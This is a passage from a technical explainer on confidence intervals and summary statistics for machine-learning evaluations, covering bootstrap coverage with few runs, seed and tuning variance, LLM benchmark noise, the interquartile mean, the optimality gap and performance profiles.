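The t interval does worse when scores are skewed. Owen drew 10,000 samples of ten numbers from an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large. The table shows how often several types of 95% interval contained the true mean of 1, and their average length.

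| Interval | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap t | 94.2% | 1.87 |
| Bootstrap t with beta weights | 93.1% | 1.52 |
| Student t | 90.0% | 1.33 |
| BCa bootstrap | 87.7% | 1.17 |

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts which percentiles it uses to allow for bias and skew. According to textbook theory, it is better than the plain percentile method for large samples, but in Owen's small samples its coverage was too low for every distribution tested.

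The bootstrap t keeps the form of the t interval but estimates the multipliers from the data. For each redrawn set, it subtracts the original mean from the redrawn mean and divides the result by the redrawn set's own standard error. Percentiles of these values replace the multiplier from the t table. The two ends of the interval get separate multipliers, so the interval can extend further on one side when the data are skewed.

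With three runs, however, the standard bootstrap t interval is infinitely long. One redrawn set in nine contains the same run three times, so its standard deviation is zero and the distance is infinite. This happens often enough on both sides to make both ends of the interval infinite. Ties cause the same problem with larger samples. In some of Owen's simulations with counts, the intervals could still be infinite with 19 observations, so the same could happen when scores are numbers of exam questions solved. Owen's version with beta weights avoids this by giving every run a random positive weight instead of leaving some runs out.

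### What three runs can support

With only three runs, the nominal 95% percentile bootstrap interval for a mean is the range from the lowest score to the highest. There are 3³ = 27 equally likely ways to redraw three scores with replacement. One of them draws the lowest score all three times, so the redrawn mean equals the lowest score with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile of the redrawn means is the lowest score. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is the highest score.

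This interval misses the true mean only when all three runs land on the same side of it. If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the mean, as they are in any symmetric distribution, all three land above it with probability 1/8 and all three land below it with probability 1/8. The interval therefore misses the true mean 25% of the time, five times the 5% expected of a 95% interval.

Asking for a 99% interval doesn't help, because it gives the same range. A redrawn mean always lies within the range of the observed scores, so with N runs from a symmetric distribution, the coverage of a percentile interval cannot exceed 1 − 2/2^N. This limit is 87.5% for four runs and 93.8% for five, so 95% coverage requires at least six. The t interval can extend beyond the observed scores, and for bell-shaped scores from three runs it is on average 2.6 times as wide as their range.

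The bootstrap can fail even more badly for the probability of improvement. Suppose all three runs of one method beat all three runs of another. The first method then wins every comparison in every redrawn sample, so every estimate is 1 and the interval runs from 1 to 1. This interval leaves no room for uncertainty, even though if two methods were identical and never tied, one of them would win all nine comparisons in 10% of such experiments.

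Three runs of each method leave much uncertainty, even when every run of one beats every run of the other. Suppose the losing method always gets the same score and the other method beats it with probability p. The chance that three runs all beat it is p³, which is 2.5% when p is 0.29. Such a result is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with any probability of improvement from 0.29 to 1. With five runs each, the lower limit would still be only 0.48. This is a worst case, since most methods' scores vary from run to run, but three runs are too few to rule it out.

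The bootstrap interval is more informative when the two methods' scores overlap. The estimated probability that A beats B is 0.76, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1. Because this interval includes 0.5, the five runs of each method do not show whether A wins more than half of single-run comparisons.

### Pooling runs over many tasks

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap mainly for summaries over a whole benchmark, where it works much better. They use the stratified bootstrap, which resamples each task's runs separately, with replacement, drawing as many runs as the task originally had. The summary, such as the mean over all tasks, is then calculated from all the redrawn scores. After 50,000 repetitions, the 95% confidence interval extends from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the summaries. Resampling within each task keeps the mix of tasks the same, so an easy task cannot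 appear twice while a hard one disappears.

Pooling helps because lucky runs on some tasks partly cancel unlucky runs on others. If single runs have the same standard deviation on each of 26 games, the standard error of the average over all the games is about five times smaller than that of the mean for one game. The distribution of the average also tends towards a bell curve, even if the scores on each game do not. The redrawn summaries also no longer collect at the extremes. With three runs per task, the lowest possible value comes up in one redraw in 27 for a single task, one in 729 for two tasks, and practically never for 26.

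Redrawing N runs gives a variance that is, on average, only (N − 1)/N of the true variance, and averaging over more tasks does not correct this. For the mean over a large number of tasks, a nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value about 89% of the time with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten. With one run per task, every redraw gives the same scores, so the interval has zero width.

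To test coverage, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 200 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k and treated the result from all 200 runs as the true value. Then they drew 10,000 small sets of runs, calculated an interval from each and counted how many intervals contained that value.

For the mean score on a single game, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and on many games its coverage was still too low with 30. This is because DER's scores on most games are skewed, include rare extreme values or form several separate clusters. For summaries over all 26 games (the mean, the median and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores), 5 to 10 runs per game were enough, but 3 were not.

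With three runs per task, Agarwal and colleagues suggest setting the nominal confidence level above 95% to get actual coverage of 95%. By the calculation above, the nominal level would need to be about 98.4%. This works for a summary over many tasks but not for a single task, where every high level gives the same interval.

They also compared four kinds of bootstrap interval. The plain percentile interval had the best coverage while staying narrow, and BCa did less well, as in Owen's simulations. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, however, found that BCa usually had better coverage than the percentile method for means, particularly with small samples and skewed scores. Neither method is safe for every kind of data, and choosing between them matters less than having enough runs.

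The Atari test is good evidence, but it covers one algorithm on one benchmark. It also makes the intervals look slightly more reliable than they are, because the small sets came from the same 200 runs that defined the true value. A set of 30 is 15% of those runs, so its mean tends to be closer to that value than the mean of 30 new runs would be. Random variation also averages out less on a benchmark with only six tasks, such as the version of the DeepMind Control Suite described earlier, so the result for 26 games does not guarantee that five runs are enough there.

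### Intervals for the average probability of improvement

The same procedure gives an interval for the average probability of improvement. For each task, it redraws the runs of method X and the runs of method Y separately and counts the wins again, then averages the results over the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times and take the percentiles as before. If the whole interval lies above 0.5, the data support the claim that X wins more than half of single-run comparisons on average across the tasks.

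The variance formula for the Mann–Whitney U statistic gives a rough estimate of how precise such an average can be. If two methods have identical score distributions on every task, the true value is 0.5, and about 95% of estimates fall within the distance from 0.5 given in the table.

| Tasks | 3 runs of each method | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.50 | ±0.38 | ±0.26 |
| 6 | ±0.20 | ±0.15 | ±0.11 |
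| 16 | ±0.12 | ±0.09 | ±0.06 |
| 26 | ±0.10 | ±0.07 | ±0.05 |

With three runs on one task, an estimate anywhere from 0 to 1 would not be surprising. Three runs on each of 26 games (78 in total) are nearly as informative as five runs on each of 16 games (80 in total).

Clean sweeps can still make the bootstrap interval for the average too narrow. When one method wins every comparison on a task, every resample gives the same estimate for that task, so the task adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty. With three runs per method and 26 tasks, two identical methods would produce between two and three clean sweeps on average. With ten runs, a clean sweep between identical methods is extremely rare, so one probably reflects a real difference.

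### Failures that ten runs can miss

Every interval so far estimates the spread of scores from the observed runs, so it can miss a rare failure. Patterson and colleagues show this with DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation problem. Most runs score well, but about 5% score far below the rest. The chance that ten runs include no failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

In the example, all ten runs went well. With no failures among them, the sample mean was too high and the spread looked small. Four of the plotted intervals, including the t interval and the percentile bootstrap, were too optimistic and missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs.

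The t multiplier cannot correct this, because it allows for error in estimating the spread of normally distributed scores, not for a second cluster of scores missing from the sample. The bootstrap cannot correct it either, because it resamples only the observed runs. If failures lower the true mean so much that every interval computed from a failure-free sample misses it, coverage cannot exceed the probability of seeing at least one failure.

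| Runs | Chance of at least one failure if 5% of runs fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 59 | 95% |

Patterson and colleagues report that in this example about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate estimate of the mean. Those numbers look too low as a general rule, because a researcher using 20 runs would still see no failure in more than a third of experiments. Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested, so PuddleWorld is not a contrived exception.

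They recommend the percentile bootstrap by default, and the t interval if a plot of the scores looks roughly bell-shaped. This is reasonable for the 30 or more runs that they often use. With three to ten runs on one task, the t interval is usually the better default, because the percentile interval is too narrow even for bell-shaped scores. A plot of five scores also reveals little about the distribution they came from. If a method is known to fail occasionally, neither interval is reliable with so few runs, and the individual scores should be published with the interval.

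### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Some intervals are mathematically guaranteed to have at least 95% coverage for every distribution of scores, including one like DQN's. For a mean, such an interval requires known limits on the scores. As Owen explains, Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no useful guaranteed interval for a mean exists without an assumption of this kind.

Suppose a method scores 100 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and −1,000,000 in the other. Its true mean is about −900, yet in 99% of ten-run experiments every run scores 100. An interval that allowed for this possibility would have to extend below −900 whenever all ten runs scored 100. Since the rare score could be even lower, no finite lower limit would be safe.

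If every score must lie between two known values, a rare score can only do limited damage. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a guaranteed interval:

mean ± (highest possible score − lowest possible score) × √(3.69 / 2N),

where N is the number of runs and 3.69 is the natural logarithm of 40, the value for 95% coverage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interval extends 0.78 either side of the mean with three runs, 0.61 with five and 0.43 with ten. Three runs that averaged 0.5 would therefore give an interval that includes every possible score.

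In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, Hoeffding intervals were typically more than three times as wide as t or percentile intervals. The Bernstein interval, which also uses the observed spread, contained the true mean in the PuddleWorld example but covered most of the range of possible means. Patterson and colleagues needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm with the Bernstein interval, compared with 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

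Statisticians have found narrower guaranteed intervals. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) proved that a new family of limits on the mean has guaranteed coverage, requiring only that the range of scores is known. One of these limits is always at least as tight as Anderson's 1969 limit, which is always at least as tight as Hoeffding's. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proposes an interval about as tight as the t interval. Its simulations were consistent with guaranteed coverage, but the paper only conjectures the guarantee.

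Burushkina and Thomas (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean*, derive confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage for the interquartile mean (IQM). Reinforcement learning researchers usually report the IQM with percentile bootstrap intervals, which have no such guarantee and may miss the true IQM more often than their stated confidence level allows. To make the guarantee precise, Burushkina and Thomas first define the IQM as a property of the whole distribution of scores, like a true mean, and not just as a calculation on the observed runs.

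Coverage is easier to guarantee for the IQM than for the mean because the IQM ignores the lowest and highest quarters of the distribution. A disaster in one run out of 1,000 has no effect on it, however low the score, so Bahadur and Savage's argument does not apply. But if the possible scores have no known limits, an interval with finite limits still cannot guarantee 95% coverage for the IQM of one task with ten runs or fewer. No run comes from the lowest quarter of the distribution in 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of ten-run experiments. If slightly more than a quarter of a method's runs were disasters, the true IQM could be extremely low, yet more than 5% of ten-run experiments would include no disasters.

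With 30 runs, a finite guaranteed interval is possible even without known limits on the scores. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with 95% probability that, for every score, the observed share of runs below it is within 25 percentage points of the true share. That is just enough to put limits on the middle half of the distribution. The interval would be very wide, because its lower end would have to allow for the possibility that scores near the bottom of the sample are typical. On a benchmark, researchers usually calculate the IQM from the runs on all tasks together, which gives many more scores, but those scores no longer come from a single distribution.

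Even an interval with guaranteed coverage of the IQM would not reflect DQN's failures on PuddleWorld, because the 5% of runs that fail are all in the lowest quarter, which the IQM leaves out.

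## What has to be repeated: seeds, tuning, tasks and test questions

A confidence interval accounts only for the sources of variation included in the experiment. If a researcher trains a method five times with new seeds but keeps the same settings, tasks and test questions, the interval reflects how much the score varies with the seed, but not how much it would change with other settings, tasks or questions.

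A confidence interval can also leave out the variation between seeds. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), the researchers trained language models from three seeds, averaged the results over the seeds and resampled only the test problems. They note that their intervals therefore exclude the uncertainty from training.

### Which sources of chance matter most

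Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation on five deep-learning tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, judging whether a text is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only the random draws for that source.

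The choice of data was the largest source of variance. Each run used a new training set, drawn at random from the available examples, and was tested on examples left out of that draw. The variance from starting weights was generally less than half as large, and about the same as the variance from the order of the training examples.

Much of the variation from data comes from the limited size of the test set. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on random test sets of 1,000 examples will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, even without retraining. On the three classification tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues checked, this formula roughly matched the variation they observed.

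Tuning also makes results vary by chance. Before the final training, researchers try different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and keep the ones that score best. A lucky trial can make mediocre settings look best. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with each of three common search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search. On average, the final scores varied about as much as they did with different starting weights.

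Many researchers vary only the starting weights, so they miss most of this variation. The sources of variation may rank differently in reinforcement learning, because each of the five tasks uses a fixed dataset, while a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data.

### Why more seeds stop helping

Researchers usually tune a method once and then train it with several seeds. These runs are not independent, because if the tuning happened to find unusually good settings, every run benefits.

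Suppose the variance of a single run is σ², and the luck of the tuning accounts for a share ρ of it. Any two runs with the same tuning then have a correlation of ρ. Averaging k runs divides the part specific to each run, (1 − ρ)σ², by k, but it does not reduce the shared part, ρσ². The variance of the average is therefore

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ².

The term σ²/k is the variance of the average of k independent runs. The other term comes from sharing the tuning, and it grows towards ρσ² as k increases. Adding runs therefore can't make the average more precise than an average of 1/ρ runs that were each tuned separately.

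In the table, single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points and ρ is 0.3. The standard errors are in points.

| Runs | True standard error, separate tunings | True standard error, one shared tuning | Typical standard error calculated from runs with a shared tuning | Actual coverage of their 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.22 | 0.53 | 65% |
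| 100 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 0.17 | 23% |

When all runs share one tuning, going from 5 to 100 runs barely makes the average more accurate, but it makes the confidence interval much narrower, so the interval misses the true value more often. The calculated standard error is too small because it is based on the differences between runs, and these don't reflect the chance error from tuning, which all the runs share.

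Comparing two methods makes this worse, because each has its own tuning. In this example, two equally good methods would differ by more than 3 points in about 5% of comparisons even with unlimited seeds.

The t interval is correct for someone who plans to use the published settings, because they only need to know how the method performs with those settings. It is too narrow for a claim that the method is better in general, including for people who will tune it themselves.

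Tuning separately for every run takes a lot of computing time. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 separately tuned runs took 1,070 hours, about 51 times as long as the 21 hours needed for 100 runs that shared one tuning.

How well tuning only once works depends on what else varies between runs. When only the starting weights varied, adding more runs never made the average more precise than the average of about two separately tuned runs. By the formula, that means a correlation between runs of at least 0.5. When everything except the tuning varied, the average became as precise as that of 2 to 100 separately tuned runs, depending on the task, with no extra compute.

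Adding sources of variation between runs makes their average more precise because the runs then have less in common. For instance, if every run uses the same test examples, an unusually easy test set raises all the scores, but if each run uses different ones, the effects of easy and hard test sets partly cancel in the average.

### How a method would do on other tasks

The stratified bootstrap redraws runs but keeps the tasks fixed, so its interval applies only to the tasks in the benchmark. To estimate how a method would do on other tasks of the same kind, researchers can redraw the tasks as well.

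The resulting interval is usually much wider. Suppose a method's average normalized scores on 26 games have a standard deviation of 1.0 across games, and single runs on the same game have a standard deviation of 0.2. With five runs per game, the standard error of the overall mean is 0.2/√130 ≈ 0.018 for these 26 games. For the population of games they represent, it is about 1.0/√26 ≈ 0.20, which is 11 times as large. Reducing this larger error would require more games, because more runs per game would hardly change it.

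A comparison between two methods is less affected, because a game that is hard for one method is often hard for the other. If one method's lead over the other has a standard deviation of 0.3 across games, the standard error of its average lead is about 0.06.

In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), the top-ranked model depended heavily on the choice of tasks. The researchers redrew the tasks 10,000 times and ranked the models each time. TGTree, a model that uses the tree structure of sentences, came first in 52% of the redraws, and Pause-2, a baseline without trees, came first in 42%. Without one task, BoolQ, TGTree's share fell to 27% and Pause-2's rose to 67%.

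Redrawing tasks treats a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population, but benchmark designers rarely choose tasks at random. A benchmark may also have too few tasks to redraw reliably. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers often use only three to five datasets, and redrawing three tasks is as unreliable as redrawing three runs. With so few tasks, showing the result for each one is more useful.

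### Repeated answers and test questions

A language model's score can vary for three reasons. Retraining the model would produce a slightly different one, asking the same model the same question again may produce a different answer, and another set of equally suitable questions may be easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers "prediction noise" and the variation between sets of questions "data noise".

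For a single trained model, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + variance of a single answer / K) / Q,

where Q is the number of questions and K is the number of answers to each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance of a single answer is 1/6. For a 30-question test, such as one year's two 15-question AIME exams taken together, this gives the following standard errors.

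| Answers per question | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 |

The formula for runs that share a tuning also applies to answers that share a question, here with ρ = 1/3. Repeating the exam soon stops helping, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 30 questions.

Whether that uncertainty matters depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of that kind). An interval for generalized accuracy must be wider than one for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions. NIST illustrates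 this with results from 22 language models.

Wang shows the difference with two models that never change their answers. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second is certainly better on those questions. But a different set of 100 questions could easily change either score by 5 points, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better in general.

Using the same questions for both models makes comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a researcher who compares only the overall scores of two models that each solve about half the problems needs a difference of 11 points for significance at the 5% level. Subtracting the scores problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, because models tend to find the same problems hard. Also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

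Some questions also depend on one another. Reading tests often include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found a standard error on DROP, one such test, of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when allowing for the shared passages.

### Three training runs and 1,000 questions

Suppose a team trains a model three times and tests each version on the same 1,000 questions, and the average accuracy is 80%. Treating the 3,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 3,000), or 0.73 percentage points.

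This is too small. A hard question tends to count against all three versions, and an unlucky training run can lower the score on all 1,000 questions. In squared percentage points, the variance of a single answer is about 1,600. Suppose that half of this comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and that the true accuracies of different training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of the average is then

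2²/3 + 800/1,000 + 800/3,000 = 1.33 + 0.80 + 0.27 = 2.40,

where the three terms come from training, the choice of questions and individual answers. The standard error is √2.40, or 1.55 points, more than twice the first estimate. With a million questions, the first method would give a standard error of 0.02 points, but the true one would still be 1.15 because there are only three training runs.

The training seed matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Wang compared language models that differed only in their training seed. On the NQ benchmark, tests based on the questions gave significant differences more often than chance alone would produce, but on HellaSwag they gave them less often. A test of this kind can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that its training method is better, because the same method with another seed might have produced a worse model.

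### Redrawing training runs, then questions

A hierarchical bootstrap accounts for both training runs and questions by resampling the runs first and then the questions. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one in *How Much, Then Where* to compare FACTOR, their new method for training language-model agents, with an older method called SERL. They trained agents with each method using three seeds in each of three environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 test instructions.

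For each environment, the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw three seeds with replacement from the three available, 42, 43 and 1337. The draw might give 42, 42 and 1337.
2. For each seed drawn, redraw the test items with replacement. The two copies of seed 42 get different sets of items.
3. Calculate FACTOR's lead over SERL on the redrawn results.

Ma and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the leads. On WebShop, FACTOR led by 2.4 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.2.

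The paper warns that the interval's coverage is only approximate with three seeds, because there are so few ways to resample them. The interval is probably too narrow. FACTOR led by 2.40, 3.43 and 1.37 points with the three seeds, and a t interval from these three numbers runs from −0.2 to 5.0.

Ma and colleagues consider it stronger evidence that FACTOR did better in all nine comparisons (three seeds in each of three environments). If the methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. But some of the published scores do not fit the test described in the paper, which lists WebShop scores such as 78.31% even though a thousand pass-or-fail results can only give multiples of 0.1%. The example illustrates the procedure well, but the numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

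The procedure also has a weakness that more seeds would not fix. All three training runs are evaluated on the same instructions, but the procedure redraws the instructions separately for each run, as if each had its own set. Unusually hard and easy sets then partly cancel out. In the earlier example with 80% accuracy, this would reduce the contribution from the choice of questions from 0.80 to 0.27.

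A crossed bootstrap avoids this by drawing one set of questions and using it for every run. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) applies the same idea to an experiment with 20 secret words, each with its own language model, and a set of prompts used for all of them. Each resample redraws both the words and the prompts, and includes every combination of the redrawn words and prompts.

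If a model answers each question several times, redrawing the answers as well as the questions in a bootstrap counts the random variation in the answers twice, because each question's average already includes it. In a simulation with 200 questions and five answers to each, *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, found that redrawing whole questions with all their answers gave 95.2% coverage. Redrawing the answers within each question as well gave 98.9%, with intervals about 31% wider. The double counting has an especially large effect here because the simulated questions were all about equally hard.

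### Small question sets and automated judges

The usual interval for accuracy extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which can give absurd results when there are few questions. If a model answers 27 of 30 questions correctly, the interval runs from 79% to 101%. If it answers all 30 correctly, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model could never make a mistake.

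*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this interval on simulated results. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which explains why averages over many questions roughly follow a bell curve.) With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

For small question sets, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy instead of from the score. It runs from 74% to 97% for 27 correct answers out of 30, and from 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

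The shortfall that Bowyer and colleagues found depends partly on their simulation, which drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%. Many of these were near the extremes, where the usual interval does worst. For a model that gets about half of 100 questions right, the usual interval is nearly as good as the Wilson interval.

With more questions, the choice of method matters less. Miller considers the usual formula good enough for large question sets, while Indeed prefers the bootstrap because it also works for measures other than accuracy. In Indeed's simulation with 200 questions and five answers to each, the bootstrap had 95.2% coverage and the usual formula had 94.7%.

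None of these intervals accounts for errors in grading. Many evaluations use another language model as a judge, and a lenient judge raises the score on every question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53 to 70% too small in two applications, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error, just as adding seeds doesn't reduce the error from tuning that all the seeds share.

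One of Messing's applications used 141 items from a safety benchmark. Differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and disagreements about particular items for another 17%. Messing estimates that using three judges and three versions of the prompt, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating every judgement eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

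## Summaries over many tasks: interquartile mean, optimality gap and performance profiles

The probability of improvement doesn't measure the size of a gain, so it needs to be reported with a summary of each method's scores. On a benchmark with many tasks, which method looks better can depend on the choice of summary. Suppose methods G and H each play five games, four times per game, and get the normalized scores below, where 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an average human.

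| Game | Runs of G | G's average | Runs of H | H's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 7, 11 | 7 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2.1 | 1.5 |

H's average probability of improvement over G is 0.61, because H wins most comparisons on the first three games. This average would be the same whether G scored 3 or 300 on game 5.

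### What the mean and the median leave out

Game 5 accounts for most of G's mean of 1.76 over the five games and makes G appear to play far better than a human. H's mean over the five games is 0.74, but without game 5, H averages 0.55 and G averages 0.45.

The median of the five game averages is 0.5 for G and 0.6 for H. Game 5 does not distort the median, but large changes in other games can also leave it unchanged. If G scored zero in every run of games 1 and 2, its median would still be 0.5, because game 3 would still be in the middle.

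### The interquartile mean and the optimality gap

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) in place of the median. To calculate it, we put the scores from all runs on all tasks in one list, sort them, drop the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest:

IQM = (sum of the middle half of the scores) / (number of scores in the middle half).

G has 20 scores, so we drop the lowest five (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) and the highest five (1.2, 4, 6, 7, 11). The other ten add up to 5.4, so G's IQM is 0.54. H's is 0.62.

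Doubling all of G's scores on game 5 would leave its IQM unchanged. If all of G's scores on games 1 and 2 were zero, its IQM would drop to 0.44, because three of the eight zeros would be in the middle half of its scores.

For the mean, they suggest the optimality gap as an alternative. It measures how far runs fall short of a target γ (gamma), usually 1:

optimality gap = (1/MN) × [sum over all runs of max(0, γ − score)],

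where M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs on each. A run that scores 0.3 has a gap of 0.7, and a run that scores 1 or more has a gap of zero. Lower values are better. With a target of 1, the optimality gap is the same as 1 minus the mean of the scores after lowering every score above 1 to exactly 1.

| Summary | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.76 | 0.74 |
| Median of the game averages | 0.50 | 0.60 |
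| IQM | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.36 |

G is ahead only on the mean. The optimality gap makes sense when reaching the target score is enough, for example if the aim is to match human players. If scores above the target still matter, it leaves out real progress, such as G's on game 5.

### Reading a performance profile

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores as a curve. For each score level τ (tau), it gives the share of runs that score higher:

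profile(τ) = (number of runs scoring above τ) / MN.

| Score level τ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of G's runs above it | 75% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Share of H's runs above it | 100% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 0% |

The formula leaves out runs that score exactly τ. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes them, which would raise H's share at 0.5 from 60% to 75%. The choice matters mainly when many runs have the same score.

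The curve shows most of the other summaries. The median run's score is where the curve falls through 50%. If no score is negative, the area under the whole curve is the mean, and the area above the curve between 0 and 1 is the optimality gap. The IQM is the average of the scores where the curve lies between 75% and 25%.

G's and H's curves cross at a score of 0.7. H has more runs above any score lower than that, so it is the better choice for avoiding very poor results. G is better for reaching very high scores, because it has more runs above any score higher than 0.7. The crossing also explains why the summaries disagree, since the optimality gap depends only on the curve up to 1, while G's mean depends mostly on the part above 1.

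If one curve is never below the other and is higher somewhere, the first method's pooled scores stochastically dominate the second's. Curves for large benchmarks usually cross, but not always. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compares three algorithms on Atari 100k with five seeds each and reports that its method, MeanQ-BBF, is ahead of one rival, Scaled BBF, across the full range of scores.

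Even then, the method with the higher curve may lose on most tasks, because the profile does not show which task each score came from. Suppose method X scores 2.9, 0.9 and 1.9 on three games and method Y scores 2, 3 and 1, with no variation between runs. Y's sorted scores are 1, 2 and 3 and X's are 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9, so Y's curve is never below X's, but X beats Y on two of the three games. A profile and the probability of improvement for each task therefore complement each other.

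Some papers plot the share of tasks whose average score exceeds each level. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to plot the share of runs, because a curve based on averages from a few runs is biased and usually noisier. One extreme run can also shift the curve of averages by a whole task, which in the example is a fifth of the total height. The same run would shift a curve that counts runs by a twentieth.

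They also add a 95% confidence band from the stratified bootstrap. The band applies to each score level separately, so the true curve has more than a 5% chance of falling outside it at some score level.

### How many runs the median and the IQM need

The main argument for the IQM over the median is that it needs fewer runs to detect an improvement. In the earlier test with artificially raised SPR scores, the median needed 25 to 100 runs per game, depending on the size of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues found that the IQM could detect the same improvements with far fewer runs.

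The median is less precise than the IQM because it uses fewer runs directly. With 26 games and N runs per game, the median is the average of the two middle games' scores, so it directly uses only 2N runs. The IQM averages the middle half of all the runs, or 13N. If single runs vary equally on every game and the games' scores are far apart, the median has roughly 13/2 = 6.5 times the variance of the IQM and needs that many times more runs to be as precise. The difference is smaller when several games have similar scores near the middle, because if one has a bad result, another can take its place in the median.

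The IQM is also much less biased. For SPR, the median's bias was about 0.05 points of normalized score and the IQM's was about 0.006. (The figure of 0.03 given earlier is the median's bias with five runs.)

However, the IQM and the median estimate different quantities, so the IQM's precision is a good reason to choose it only if the researcher wants to know about the middle half of the scores.

### Rankings that change with the summary

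Agarwal and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 55 Atari games after 200 million frames of training, a much longer test than Atari 100k. The choice of median, IQM, mean or optimality gap changed how the algorithms ranked.

The mean was especially sensitive to a single game. The algorithms DreamerV2 and M-IQN both had normalized scores above 50 on the game James Bond. A score of 50 on one of 55 games adds 0.91 to the mean, nearly as much as playing every game at human level.

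The profiles of two other algorithms, IQN and Rainbow, crossed at a score of about 2. Rainbow had more runs above thresholds lower than this, and IQN had more above higher thresholds. Rainbow therefore has the smaller optimality gap, although IQN could still have the higher mean.

The optimality gap also ranked the algorithms differently from the median and the IQM. The paper takes this as a sign that newer algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse on games where agents still played below human level.

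A researcher who sees all four summaries before choosing one can usually find one that favours the new method. The best protection is to choose the main summary before running the experiment and to publish it with the other three and the score from every run.

### What trimming removes

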